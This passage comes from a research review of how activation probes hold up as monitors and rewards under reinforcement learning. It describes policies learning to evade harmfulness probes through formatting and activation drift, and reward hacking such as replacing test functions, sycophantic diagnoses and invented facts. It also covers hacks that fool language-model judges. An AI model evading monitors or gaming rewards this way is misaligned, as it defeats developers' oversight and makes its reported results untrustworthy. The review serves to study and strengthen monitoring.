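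An average score also doesn't show whether the responses that evaded the probe were the useful ones. Suppose both averages for Llama 3 come from the same 300 responses. The 75% that the probe missed would average only 2.07 if the 25% it caught all scored 5, but 3.4 if the caught responses all scored 1. So the run may have produced many harmful answers that evaded the probe, or mostly poor answers that hardly needed flagging.

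The same calculation makes the Llama 2 evidence look stronger. The responses missed by Llama 2's mean-pooled MLP probe averaged at least 4.29, and those missed by its median-pooled linear probe at least 4.23. The lower limit is 2.85 for Llama 2's mean-pooled linear probe and 2.68 for Qwen's. The best evidence that a policy can stay harmful while evading a probe therefore comes from the first two Llama 2 probes, rather than from the mean-pooled linear probe that Gupta and Jenner used on all three models.

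The larger models also failed to evade the max-pooling probe, but in a different way from Llama 2. They kept answering harmful requests, with almost perfect StrongREJECT scores, and the probe kept flagging their answers. The evasion rate rose from 0.006 to 0.058 on Llama 3 and to 0.044 on Qwen, which is only 16 and 11 more missed responses out of 300.

The reward formula may explain why some runs collapsed and others ignored the probe. A policy that finds no response that is both useful and unflagged can still give a harmful answer that gets flagged or produce unflagged gibberish. With a weight of 1 on the behaviour term and $\lambda$ on the probe term, and leaving aside the length term, a perfect harmful answer that gets flagged scores $0.5 - \lambda$ and unflagged gibberish scores −0.5. The harmful answer therefore gets the higher reward when $\lambda$ is below 1, and gibberish does when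 it is above 1. Gupta and Jenner's search covered reward weights on both sides of this point, so the contrast between Llama 2 and the larger models may have more to do with those weights than with the models.

Llama 3's run against the attention probe differs from the others. Its StrongREJECT score of 1.08 means that the answers were almost worthless, yet the probe flagged 99% of them. The policy lost the harmful behaviour and still didn't evade the probe, perhaps because it was earning little except the reward for length. Whatever the reason, this run is not evidence that the attention probe withstands a policy that stays harmful. That evidence comes from the Llama 2 and Qwen runs.

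Two of Gupta and Jenner's tables give slightly different StrongREJECT scores for Llama 2. The scores for the mean-pooled linear and attention runs are 3.85 and 4.45 in one table, and 3.72 and 4.04 in the other. The evasion rates for these runs are the same in both tables, and the differences do not affect any conclusion.

### Probes that played no part in training

A developer might train against one probe and keep another as an independent check. Gupta and Jenner tested whether that works by training Llama 2 to evade only a mean-pooled linear probe and measuring how well the other probes caught its responses. They also trained a control model to score well on StrongREJECT without any probe term, to separate the effect of the probe from that of reinforcement learning itself.

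The evasion also worked against the other vulnerable probes (the linear probe with median pooling and the MLP probes with mean or median pooling), but not against max-pooled probes or attention probes. A reserve probe is therefore of little use if it shares the weakness of the probe used in training, even if its architecture is different. For example, an MLP probe with mean pooling would have failed along with the linear probe.

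This test gives max pooling some support that the direct runs could not. The policy had learned to lower its average probe score while still writing harmful answers, but max-pooled probes still caught tokens in those answers. Because the policy was never penalised for setting off the max-pooled probes, the test shows only that learning to evade a mean-pooled probe did not also teach the policy to evade max-pooled ones.

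The learned evasion also worked on kinds of prompts not seen in training. Gupta and Jenner tested a trained Llama 3 model on several sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The model evaded its linear probe on most of them, except jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation and jailbreaks that include many example exchanges. Both contain assistant replies that the model did not write, and the training had included only simple, single requests. The model evaded a new linear probe, fitted on 800 samples drawn from all the jailbreaks, even more successfully than it evaded the original one.

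Probes on a different model were much harder to evade. Gupta and Jenner ran responses written by the trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 policies through the altered version of Qwen, using probes fitted on Qwen's own activations. Llama 2's responses noticeably reduced recall only at Qwen's early layers, and Llama 3's had almost no effect at any layer. This suggests that the evasion depended a good deal on how the original model represents text. It also suggests that probing a second model could be a defence, though neither policy had been trained against Qwen's probes.

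Gupta and Jenner also tested an anomaly detector as a backup. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to activations from harmless responses and measured how far new activations lay from it. The detector did not reliably catch the trained policy, but this result doesn't mean much because the detector was weak. At 1% FPR, it caught less than 1% of responses to two known kinds of jailbreak, although at 5% FPR it caught 64% and 89% of them.

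Learning to evade the probe did not clearly reduce the models' general abilities. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following, most of the drop in score came from the earlier fine-tuning that removed refusals. Training against the probe then left the score almost unchanged or raised it. Gupta and Jenner think the StrongREJECT reward may have made the models better at following instructions. Developers of monitors therefore can't count on a drop in general benchmark scores to reveal that a model is evading the probe.

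### Whether max pooling left the policy anything to learn from

A probe can survive reinforcement learning because evasion is hard or because the reward rarely provides a signal for learning it. The formula for $P$ suggests that the second explanation may apply to max pooling. With a maximum, $P$ can only be 0 or 1, so it will often be the same for all eight responses in a group and cancel out. With a mean, $P$ can also take values between 0 and 1, so the policy gets credit for small improvements. This explanation is an inference from the reward formula, and Gupta and Jenner do not report it as a finding.

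Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, point out that a gradient through the probe would also directly lower a given response's score. Training could then make progress even if the probe flagged every response in the group. Gupta and Jenner's policies had no such gradient, so they depended on the probe missing some responses by chance.

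The recall figures from before training roughly indicate how often such misses would happen. Under max pooling, applying the threshold before or after pooling gives the same result, so a recall of 0.994 means that $P$ is 0 for 0.6% of harmful responses. If these misses fall at random, only 5% of groups of eight contain one. The linear max-pooled probes on Llama 3 and Qwen started with this recall, and the policies went on to ignore the probe. A plausible explanation for those two runs is that misses were too rare to provide enough training signal.

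This explanation fits the Llama 2 runs less well. The median of a set of zeros and ones is also 0 or 1, except in an exact tie, so the median-pooled probes rewarded partial progress no more than the max-pooled ones did. At the recall measured before training, 31% of groups would contain a response that the median-pooled MLP probe missed, and 25% would contain one that the max-pooled probe missed, so the two policies started with a similar amount of information. The policy trained against the median-pooled probe learned to write harmful answers that the probe missed, while the one trained against the max-pooled probe collapsed into gibberish. The second policy could therefore find responses with a low maximum score, but not useful ones.

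That difference is consistent with a maximum being harder to evade than a median, which can stay low even when almost half of the tokens score high. The responses that a max-pooled probe misses by chance may also be the weakest answers, in which case reinforcing them would lead the policy away from harmful content altogether. Checking this would require knowing which responses received $P = 0$ during training and how StrongREJECT graded them, because the final scores don't show it.

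The attention probes are less open to the objection. With mean pooling, an attention probe's $P$ is also the share of tokens above the threshold, so small improvements should in principle have been rewarded. Yet the evasion rate stayed at 0.02 on Llama 2 and reached only 0.018 on Qwen. The reward signal could still have been flat if context pushed every token in a harmful response above the threshold, because $P$ would then be 1 for every such response. But the flat signal would then come from how thoroughly the probe detects the behaviour, and not merely from how the reward adds up its scores.

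It is also unclear how the probe penalty was computed. In an informal summary of the work, Gupta and Jenner describe it as 1 if the probe fires and 0 if it does not, but the fuller explanation on the same page thresholds each token before pooling. If the short description is right, partial progress did not reduce the penalty under mean pooling either, and the policies learned to evade mean-pooled probes from the same all-or-nothing signal as with max pooling.

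A probe that gives the policy little to learn from still has some practical value. If a developer trains with GRPO and a fixed penalty for each flag, the same shortage of signal would slow evasion in that training too. But this protection weakens if the penalty grows with the probe's score or if the run is long enough for rare misses to add up.

### Limits of the experiments

Gupta and Jenner acknowledge that a failure to evade a probe "might be due to optimization difficulties rather than fundamental robustness". In their informal summary, they write that training models to evade probes was "actually pretty hard", and this was true even of probes that eventually failed. They had to start with a threshold at which the probe rarely fired and make it stricter in stages. Otherwise, they explain, the reward was flat because it did not distinguish one flagged response from another. Models still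 did not evade the attention or max-pooled probes under the staged threshold, which makes the result somewhat stronger than if they had made a single attempt at a fixed threshold.

They suspect that evasion was hard because harmfulness is common in the text and easy to detect. If so, results for harmful answers may not carry over to lying or scheming, which they name as future work. A lie can be a single wrong number in an otherwise accurate response, so a probe for lies might have only a few informative tokens. Averaging the probe's scores could then miss the lie even before the model is trained to evade the probe. Max pooling should suit such cases better, but the model would also have fewer tokens to change to evade it.

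The experiments are also limited to three models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Qwen seemed slightly better at evasion than the smaller models after the same number of training steps, but three models from different families are not enough to establish a trend with size. A more capable policy might find phrasings that convey harmful content without any high-scoring token, which would mainly affect max pooling.

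The experiments also provide little evidence about deliberate evasion. Gupta and Jenner tried a system prompt that told the policy about the linear classifier and asked it to fool the probe, but saw no qualitative difference in the results. The policies learned by trial and error from the reward. Fel and colleagues therefore use "circumvention" instead of "obfuscation", which suggests an intent to conceal.

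By late 2026 more than one group had evidence that mean pooling is weak, because Wong and colleagues found the same problem in a quite different setting. There is less evidence for max pooling. Fel and colleagues cite Gupta and Jenner for the point that the choice between a mean and a maximum affects how easily a policy can evade a probe. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the nine-probe comparison, or a longer training run that directly rewards evading a max-pooled probe.

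## Whether the text or the activations changed

A policy can evade a probe by writing different text, or by computing different activations for the same text. Gupta and Jenner measured both effects in one of their runs and found that the changed text accounted for most of the evasion. A developer can protect a probe from changed activations by running it on an unchanged copy of the model, but the copy still processes the text the policy writes, so changes in that text can still evade the probe.

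### The swap test

For this test, Gupta and Jenner trained Llama 2 7B against a linear probe with mean pooling at layer 10. The policy made five passes through 1,000 harmful prompts, with the probe's threshold fixed at a 0.5% false positive rate, until it evaded the probe completely. They then took the trained model's responses to harmful prompts and fed them to both the trained model and the original, the model without refusals from which reinforcement learning had started. In this procedure, called token-forcing, a model computes activations for every token of a finished response but doesn't choose any of the tokens.

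The test compares three recall figures for the same probe:

| Recall | Model that wrote the responses | Model whose activations the probe scored |
|---|---|---|
| $R_0$ | Original | Original |
| $R_1$ | Trained | Original |
| $R_2$ | Trained | Trained |

Only the text differs between the first two rows, and only the activations differ between the last two. The total loss of recall therefore splits into two parts:

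$$R_0 - R_2 = (R_0 - R_1) + (R_1 - R_2)$$

Gupta and Jenner attribute about 70% of the loss in recall to the change in the text and the rest to the change in the activations. If recall had started at 0.95 and ended at zero, $R_1$ would be about 0.29. The probe would then miss about seven in ten of the harmful responses even when applied to the original model, before reinforcement learning.

The 70% depends partly on the order of the steps. Suppose a response scores 0.80, the new text lowers the score by 0.35, the new activations lower it by another 0.10, and the threshold is 0.40. If the text changes first, the score falls to 0.45 and the probe still flags the response. The activations then lower it to 0.35, so the miss counts as an effect of the activations, although they lowered the score much less than the text did. If the activations change first, the score falls to 0.70 and then to 0.35,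 so the same miss counts as an effect of the text. Gupta and Jenner's test always changes the text first. It leaves out the fourth combination, in which the trained model reads the original model's responses. Including that combination would show how much the order matters.

### More formatting, lower averages

To find out what had changed in the text, Gupta and Jenner sorted tokens into categories and compared how often each category occurred in the two models' responses. The trained model used far more HTML tags, punctuation and numbers, and the probe gave these tokens low scores. The frequencies of these categories differed from those of the others by two orders of magnitude.

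In an informal summary of the work, Gupta suggests that the policy began with tokens that slightly lowered the probe's score and also raised the score from the StrongREJECT grader, which may rate a well-structured list higher than unclear prose. Both parts of the reward would then have favoured formatting, so some of the extra formatting might have appeared without any probe in the reward. The swap test has no control run to show how much.

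This kind of text lowers an average the same way the neutral tokens do in the dilution example, except that the formatting had to replace other tokens because of the length term. In a 200-token response, replacing one token above the threshold with a low-scoring one lowers the share of flagged tokens by half a percentage point, and replacing 60 lowers it by 30 points.

Gupta and Jenner also cite the failure to evade max-pooled and attention probes as evidence that evasion, where it succeeded, came mostly from changes in the text, since more frequent formatting should hardly affect those probes. This is reasonable, because if the activations had moved enough to lower the scores of all harmful tokens below the threshold, the max-pooled probes should have failed too, but they still caught a policy trained to evade a mean-pooled probe. That policy came from a different run, however, so the result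 does not confirm the 70% figure.

### Evidence that the activations changed too

Gupta and Jenner also ran both models on the trained model's text and compared the probe's scores token by token. The scores differed throughout the responses, and they differed more on HTML tags and numbers than on general text.

The paper is inconsistent about which model's activations score higher. The main text says the trained model's do, while the figure caption says the original model's do. The caption is almost certainly right, because recall in the swap test fell further when the trained model processed its own text, which requires its activations to score lower. The informal summary also describes the favoured tokens as having a large negative score under the trained model.

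Gupta and Jenner then checked whether the activation effect arose only because they had fitted the old probe on the original model's own responses, which contained no such heavily formatted text. They fitted a new linear probe on the original model's activations while that model read the trained model's harmful responses, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless examples. The new probe showed a similar gap between the two models at layer 10, so unfamiliar text alone can't explain the gap.

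To find where in the network the change arose, they used patching, which here means copying the trained model's activations into a run of the original model. They did this one layer at a time and recorded the mean probe score. They patched attention heads, which move information between tokens, separately from MLPs, the small networks inside each layer that process every token on its own. Patching the MLPs lowered detection more, on average, than patching the attention heads. The largest drops came from the early layers and from layers close to the probe.

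The larger effect of the MLPs is consistent with the model having changed how it represents particular tokens more than how it combines information across the response. This is only rough evidence, because the effects of single patches may not add up to the effect of the whole change.

It is less obvious why the activations changed at all, given that no gradient passed through the probe. Fel and colleagues split the effect of training on a probe penalty into two terms. In a simplified form, let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ writes the response $y$, and $c_\theta(y)$ the penalty the probe assigns to it. The expected penalty then changes with the weights as follows:

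$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,c_\theta(y) = \sum_y c_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) + \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta c_\theta(y)$$

The first sum on the right changes which responses the policy writes. The second changes the score of a given response, and it enters training only if gradients pass through the probe. Gupta and Jenner's training used only the first sum. Also, GRPO compares responses scored by the probe under the same weights, so a weight change that lowered all their scores equally would give no response an advantage over the others.

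But the weights that determine the next token also help compute the activations, so an update that changes the text changes the activations as a side effect. Gupta's informal explanation is that the policy used its favoured tokens more and more, until they "start meaning something very different in this context". That would explain why the scores of HTML tags and numbers moved most, but it explains less well why the scores of ordinary words also fell. In Gupta's explanation, the text changes before the activations, as Wong and colleagues also observed in more ordinary training runs.

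An experiment without any training supports the same conclusion. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) asked language models to raise or lower a score computed from their own activations, showing them the score after every sentence. On the scale used, 100 points cover nearly the whole range of scores for ordinary sentences. When the models could choose what to write, Gemma-4-31B moved its score by 24 points in the requested direction and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while three other models barely moved theirs. Gemma and Qwen could move scores computed from other models' activations about as far, so they didn't need special access to their own activations.

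When Baldelli and colleagues fixed the sentence, only the activations could change. Seven of ten models showed no control over the probe's score. In the other three, the scores under the two instructions differed by at most 2 points. They also tested eight models against probes for deception and five other concepts, again with fixed sentences, and no model learned to lower the probe's score. These models had only 30 turns of feedback and no weight updates, so the result is weak evidence about what a long training run could do to activations. It does suggest that changing the text is a much easier way to move a probe's score than changing the activations alone.

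### How far the evasion carried

The Llama 3 policy failed to evade its probe on multi-turn and many-shot jailbreaks, which hints at how closely the evasion depended on the policy's own style of writing. The failure had little to do with how well the probe initially worked on each dataset. Before reinforcement learning, the probe caught every response at 1% FPR on both the many-shot attacks and those from AutoDAN, a method that searches for readable jailbreak prompts. After training, the policy evaded the probe on the AutoDAN attacks but not on the many-shot ones.

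Multi-turn and many-shot prompts contain many assistant replies that the policy didn't write. The policy may have failed to evade the probe on these prompts because it adopted the style of the earlier replies and dropped its own formatting habits. Adding only the first 20 tokens of an answer by the original model didn't prevent evasion. If training had lowered the scores of harmful text in any style, the policy should have evaded the probe on the multi-turn and many-shot prompts too.

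The new text fooled a probe on the original Llama 2 but mostly failed to fool probes on Qwen 2.5 14B, which qualifies the 70% figure. The evasion seems to have depended on how Llama 2, or its probe, responds to particular tokens.

Llama 3's responses had almost no effect on Qwen's probes, but this result is weaker evidence than it looks. In a separate experiment with a fixed threshold, Gupta and Jenner trained Llama 3 against a probe at layer 10, and the evasion rate reached only 0.31. The policy in the transfer test was also trained against layer 10, and if it did no better, there was little evasion that could transfer to Qwen's probes. Qwen's probes were also more accurate to start with, so it would take a larger change to lower their recall.

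Neither Llama 2 nor Llama 3 scored much lower on MT-Bench after training against the probe. MT-Bench is a coarse test of general ability, but broad damage to the models should still have lowered their scores. The results are therefore evidence against the possibility that such damage shifted the activations and caused the evasion by accident.

### What a frozen reader protects

A frozen reader is an unchanged copy of a model that reads the policy's text. The probe scores the copy's activations instead of the policy's, so the penalty $c$ in the equation above no longer depends on $\theta$, and the second sum is zero. A given response always gets the same score, however much the policy's own activations shift. The policy can lower its penalty only by changing what it writes, which a person or another model can inspect.

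The swap test shows that running probes on a frozen copy of the model can't guarantee that the student won't learn to evade them. Goodfire uses a frozen copy for its reward probes and presents this as a way to train at scale without such evasion. $R_1$ is the recall that a frozen copy of the original Llama 2 would have had on the trained policy's responses. It already includes about 70% of the total loss in recall, so using a frozen copy would have prevented only the remaining 30% or so.

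Gupta and Jenner did not train against a frozen reader, so their split does not predict what would happen in that case. The policy could not change how the reader computes its activations, so it could evade the probe only through the text. It might fail, or it might change the text more than theirs did. Their split also comes from one model, one type of probe and one behaviour. A max-pooled probe might give a very different split, because formatting alone would not defeat it.

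Optimising text against a fixed score can also go wrong when the policy gives up the bad behaviour. Fel and colleagues rewarded models for low harmfulness scores from a probe on a frozen copy of the model, and in long runs the answers turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals. These answers contained little harmful content, but they were no longer useful. Anyone who reads the responses can at least see this failure.

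The swap test is most useful to a developer for diagnosing why a probe's recall fell. If recall falls when the original model reads the new text, a frozen reader won't help much, and the probe needs a better pooling rule or training examples of the new style. If recall falls only when the trained model reads the text, a frozen reader should recover it. In Gupta and Jenner's run, changes in the text and in the activations both lowered recall, which is a reason to combine a frozen reader with attention or max pooling. The Qwen result suggests that a reader from another model family is also worth trying, although a policy trained against such a reader could learn to write text that evades the probe.

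A frozen reader also loses some of the advantages of probes. The developer has to run a second model over every response, and that copy lacks anything the policy learned during training. If the policy has learned that a claim is false and repeats it anyway, the copy may read the claim as an honest statement. Fel and colleagues make the related point that the success of a monitor run on a separate model does not show that anyone can still read the concept in the trained model itself.

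## Training runs in which a probe is part of an ordinary reward

Gupta and Jenner rewarded their policies for evading a probe. A developer who adds a probe to an ordinary training run instead wants the policy to get better at a task, and uses the probe to discourage cheating or encourage some good behaviour. Such a reward doesn't explicitly target evasion, but the policy can still learn to evade the probe if that earns more reward than doing the task honestly. This happened when an attention-pooled probe was used to penalise cheating on programming problems. Probes on frozen readers have done better, although some made poor rewards for other reasons.

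### Three environments with a loophole

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward, without doing what the developer intended. Wong and colleagues built three environments in which a model learns to reward hack during training, without any prompt or earlier fine-tuning that encourages it.

| Environment | What earns reward | The hack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replacing the test function, so that wrong code passes |
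| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Endorsing a wrong diagnosis that the patient suggests |
| Biographies | Number of facts (counted double), share of true facts, quality of writing | Adding many invented facts |

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, using GRPO with groups of 16 responses, and repeated each set-up with ten random seeds. The model answered without writing out reasoning first. It could initially solve about 20% of the coding problems, and every run without a monitor ended in reward hacking. They count a coding run as hacked if hacks outnumber correct solutions or if the responses degenerate, meaning the share of correct solutions falls below half its original level.

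The probe read the policy's own activations rather than those of a separate frozen model. Wong and colleagues fitted the probe on data from outside the environment, because a developer usually doesn't know in advance which hack a policy will find. For coding, they used examples of deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

### Whether the attention probe held

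Wong and colleagues switched to attention pooling after finding early on that longer responses evaded their simpler probes, though they give no figures for this. The attention probe also failed. With a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution, the model still learned to hack in most runs, and the final models solved slightly fewer problems than the model had before training.

To see how the policy got past the probe, Wong and colleagues scored each response on both the original and the trained model's activations, much as in the swap test. Representation drift is the trained model's score minus the original's, and it is negative when the activations have moved in a direction that hides the behaviour. In every run with a probe penalty, the policy first found hacks whose text the probe tended to miss. Drift appeared only after hacking had become the dominant behaviour, and it averaged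 −0.24, where probe scores range from 0 to 1.

Some of the failure can be explained without learned evasion. On coding responses, the probe had a recall of only 0.51 and wrongly flagged 9.6% of good responses. Wong and colleagues calculate the average reward for hacking under a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time. A successful hack gets 3.5 points and loses 3 if the monitor flags it, for an average of 0.8. An honest attempt averages about 1.25 if the policy solves 35% of the problems and the monitor wrongly flags one attempt in ten. The other rows of this table apply the same calculation to their probes.

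| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Average reward for a hack | Average reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Deception probe, standard threshold | 0.51 | 0.096 | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Deception probe, lower threshold | 0.88 | 0.397 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Probe fitted on the hack itself | 0.92 | about 0.06 | 0.74 | 1.38 |

With the deception probe, hacking earned more reward than honest work from the start, so a policy could learn to hack despite the penalties. Wong and colleagues saw this happen when the penalty was small or recall was low.

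The averages only roughly predict how well a monitor will work, though. With a simulated monitor that is right 70% of the time, hacking still comes out ahead on average, by 1.40 to 0.65, yet that monitor did at least as well as the deception probe, which was right 76% of the time. A real probe's mistakes follow a pattern that training can find, while the simulated monitor's mistakes are random, so the policy can't find a type of hack that it tends to miss. Accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor will work during training.

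The probe's low recall may also explain why Gupta and Jenner's attention probes survived and this one didn't. Their attention probes on Llama 2 began with a recall of about 0.98. If misses occur at random, 85% of groups of eight bad responses contain no misses, and the policy learns nothing about evasion from those groups. At a recall of 0.51, a group of 16 hacks almost always contains several misses, and the policy can learn from each such group which hacks the probe misses. Gupta and Jenner's self-attention layer may also have helped. Nobody knows how much attention pooling helped in the coding environment, because there is no full set of runs for each pooling rule.

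### A probe fitted on the hack itself

Wong and colleagues also fitted a probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs. This probe separated hacks from honest code with an AUROC of 0.983. When they repeated the three runs with the same seeds and used the probe as a penalty, the model didn't hack in any of them and its activations didn't drift.

On seven new seeds the probe also suppressed hacking, but the drift reached −0.32, at least as large as with the deception probe. The size of the seed's effect is surprising, because the seed mostly determines the order of the training problems. The comparison is only three runs against seven, but the gap is large relative to the reported uncertainty. Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe has to be extremely specific to the training run to prevent evasion altogether, and that fitting one for each run would probably cost too much in production.

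One further run suggests that drift can be harmful even when the policy never hacks. It used the deception probe with the lower threshold, which initially flagged about 60% of responses. The policy never hacked during this run, so all these flags were false alarms. By step 400 the drift had reached about −0.2 and the probe flagged almost nothing, which made it more accurate on the responses the policy was writing. But when Wong and colleagues tested the probe on stored hacks from earlier runs, its recall had fallen from 89% before the run to 48% afterwards.

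Someone watching this run would have seen the model behave well and the probe raise fewer flags, even though the probe ended up missing half of all hacks. This is only one run, but it shows that false alarms alone can put enough pressure on a policy to damage a probe. A developer can detect such damage by regularly running the probe on stored examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect.

### Strong penalties and dropped responses

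Wong and colleagues varied the probe's influence on training by changing the size of the penalty, the threshold and how the penalty depended on the score. They measured this influence as the size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps. Runs in which the probe had more influence tended to hack less often (a correlation of −0.65) but drift further toward evasion (a weak correlation of −0.24 with the drift score, where negative drift means evasion).

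In that setting the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution. In 40% of runs the policy stopped trying to solve the problems and wrote trivial programs, such as one that returns its input unchanged. The penalty also applied to honest attempts that were wrong, so a trivial program that the probe didn't flag earned more than a flagged attempt, and GRPO reinforced the trivial program. The average drift in runs that collapsed against a probe was −0.62, the largest in the study.

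Screening, which only drops flagged responses, produced no drift, but some runs still learned hacks whose text the probe missed. Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to drop every hack, four of ten runs learned to hack. They had defined a hack as a response that replaces the test function and fails the real tests, so responses that replaced the function but also solved the problem stayed in the batch and earned full reward. The policy learned from these responses to replace the function.

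In medical chat, the original probe penalty hadn't reduced sycophancy at all. Wong and colleagues then combined screening with a lower threshold and easier training questions. (In the coding environment, easier problems had cut the share of unmonitored runs in which the model hacked from 100% to 60%, presumably because honest attempts earned reward more often.) The combination lowered the sycophancy rate by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and reduced performance by 1.2 points.

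This probe was a poor classifier by ordinary standards. Its AUROC was 0.65, and at the lower threshold it flagged 75% of sycophantic answers but also 48% of the others. In screening, a false alarm only removes a training example, which may be why the probe was good enough.

The biography probe worked much less well. With all the improvements, it reduced the rate of hacked biographies by only 9 points, while the best language-model judge reduced it by 86.2 points and suppressed the hack entirely. The probe had a recall of 0.68 on its test data but caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. However, judges failed in other settings, such as the coding environment, where policies learned to get past a language-model judge by adding explanations and reassuring print statements to their hacks.

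### A hallucination probe on a frozen copy

Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* (2026) also targeted invented facts, with a much better result. Goodfire trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, to correct its own false claims. One probe finds factual claims in a response, and a second classifies each claim as true or false. When the second probe classifies a claim as false, the model writes a correction, or a retraction that admits the claim may be unreliable. Two other probes grade the corrections and retractions, and these grades are the reward.

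Gemini 2.5 with web search produced the labels for fitting the probes. Using it to check every response during training would have been far too expensive. Goodfire trained for about 360 steps for roughly $2,500, and estimates that the same money would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini and web search as the judge.

Goodfire's main result, 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 held-out prompts, is for the whole system, in which the probes keep running after training and select the best of 32 candidate corrections. Goodfire attributes about 10 percentage points of the reduction to the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 12.5 points to corrections that fix individual claims. It attributes another 35 points to the effect of corrections on the text that follows, since a corrected error no longer leads to further errors. Much of that effect requires no training,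 because the original model with inline corrections already achieved a 24.9% reduction of this kind. Without inline corrections, the trained system's total reduction was 31%.

During training, the reward probes ran on activations from a frozen copy of the original model. When Goodfire later ran them on the trained model's own activations, they worked equally well. Corrections also kept improving when the probes were used to choose from more candidates, which would be hard to explain if the policy had learned to write corrections that merely score well on a probe. Goodfire concludes that the model could change its behaviour far more easily than its representations.

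That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The policy's own activations did not affect the reward, so the policy had no incentive to shift them. The result shows that 360 steps of training on text did not break the probes as a side effect, but it leaves open what would have happened if the probes had read the policy's own activations, as they did in the coding environment.

Goodfire's probes also had an easier task than the biography probe. Goodfire fitted them on Gemma's own claims and corrections, the kind of text they would grade. Wong and colleagues fitted the biography probe on a hallucination dataset from elsewhere, and it had an AUROC of 0.68. The biography reward also counted every additional fact double, true or not, and the probe's signal had to offset that. In Goodfire's set-up, the probes supplied the reward, and no other term rewarded the model for inventing facts. Any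 of these differences, or the frozen copy, could explain the gap, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

### Accurate probes that make poor rewards

A probe that rewards good responses must classify them correctly and also rank the responses that the policy currently writes, because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group. Two studies from 2026 encountered this problem, both with probes on frozen models.

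Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, trained a model to write practice problems for other models, called solvers. A problem is useful if the solver gets it right in one to three of eight attempts. Testing this directly takes eight attempts per problem, so they fitted a probe to predict usefulness from the activations of a frozen copy.

The probes were only slightly better than guessing, with balanced accuracies between 0.59 and 0.66 (0.5 is chance). Even so, training with them raised the share of programming puzzles that were useful for a 3-billion-parameter solver from 10.1% to 20.0%. Wolf and colleagues measured this share by running the solver rather than relying on the probe's scores. Training directly on the solver's results raised the share to only 14.0%, although it used more than twice as many attempts. One likely reason is that the direct label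 is all or nothing. If 10% of puzzles are useful, about two thirds of groups of four contain no useful puzzle and give the policy no training signal, whereas a probe gives each puzzle a different score.

Wolf and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration weren't enough to predict whether a probe would work as a reward. A probe can classify held-out problems well and still give nearly the same score to everything the current policy writes. They therefore measured how much each probe's reward varied across the untrained policy's responses to problems, and did a short training run with each of twelve probes. Overall, probes with more variance led to larger reward gains, with a correlation of 0.735. Most of this correlation came from the difference between mathematics and programming. Within mathematics the correlation was 0.95, but within programming, where all six probes had similar variance,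 it was −0.20. Low variance therefore suggests that a probe may work poorly as a reward, but comparing variances doesn't help to choose between probes that already have enough.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for grading answers to science questions. A rubric lists criteria that a good answer should meet. A frozen language model reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and a linear probe on the last token estimates whether the answer meets the criterion. The reward is the weighted average over all criteria. Xie and colleagues fitted probes on frozen models of four sizes and used each to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had also supplied the labels for the probes, graded the results.

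| Frozen model under the probe | Agreement with GPT-4o's labels (macro-F1) | Policy's rubric score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The policy scored 0.232 before training. Training with each of the four probes raised that score, but the most accurate probe raised it the least. Xie and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the two larger probes gave many of the policy's answers scores close to the maximum, which left little variation within each group. Four probes are too few to establish this. To check that the gains weren't limited to GPT-4o's judgments, they also ran a blind comparison, in which human judges from the research team preferred the answers of the policy trained with the 1.7B probe to the untrained policy's in 72 of 100 cases.

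The way low reward variance harms training depends on the algorithm. Standard GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so rewards of 0.990, 0.991, 0.992 and 0.993 give the same advantages as rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Small differences therefore affect the policy as strongly as large ones, even if the small differences are mostly noise.

Flat scores may have helped max-pooled probes survive Gupta and Jenner's tests, but they are a defect in a probe whose reward is meant to train a model's behavior. A developer therefore can't expect the same probe to be both effective for training and hard to evade.

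### What policies exploit when the reader is frozen

Wolf and colleagues' policy could raise its score only through the text it wrote, and training narrowed its topics. About 74% of its puzzles for the smaller solver involved sorting or ordering after training, up from 32% before. Many of these puzzles were useful, but they would not satisfy a developer who wants varied practice material. A stronger KL penalty kept the topics more varied but reduced the gain.

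In a second experiment, the policy planted bugs in real software for a 27-billion-parameter solver to fix. On software that the policy hadn't seen during training, the share of bugs of the right difficulty rose from 9.8% to 19.6%. The share that the solver never fixed rose much more, from 18.0% to 60.8%, and the share that it always fixed fell from 72.1% to 19.6%. The policy had learned to write harder bugs, but most were too hard. The probe apparently distinguished easy bugs from difficult ones better than difficult from impossible, and the policy shifted toward bugs whose difficulty the probe judged least accurately. Only 6 bugs before training and 29 after were of the right difficulty, and the experiment was a single training run.

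Wolf and colleagues found both failures because they also ran the solver and counted topics. The probe's scores kept rising and would not have revealed either failure.

### Lie detectors and the route to honesty

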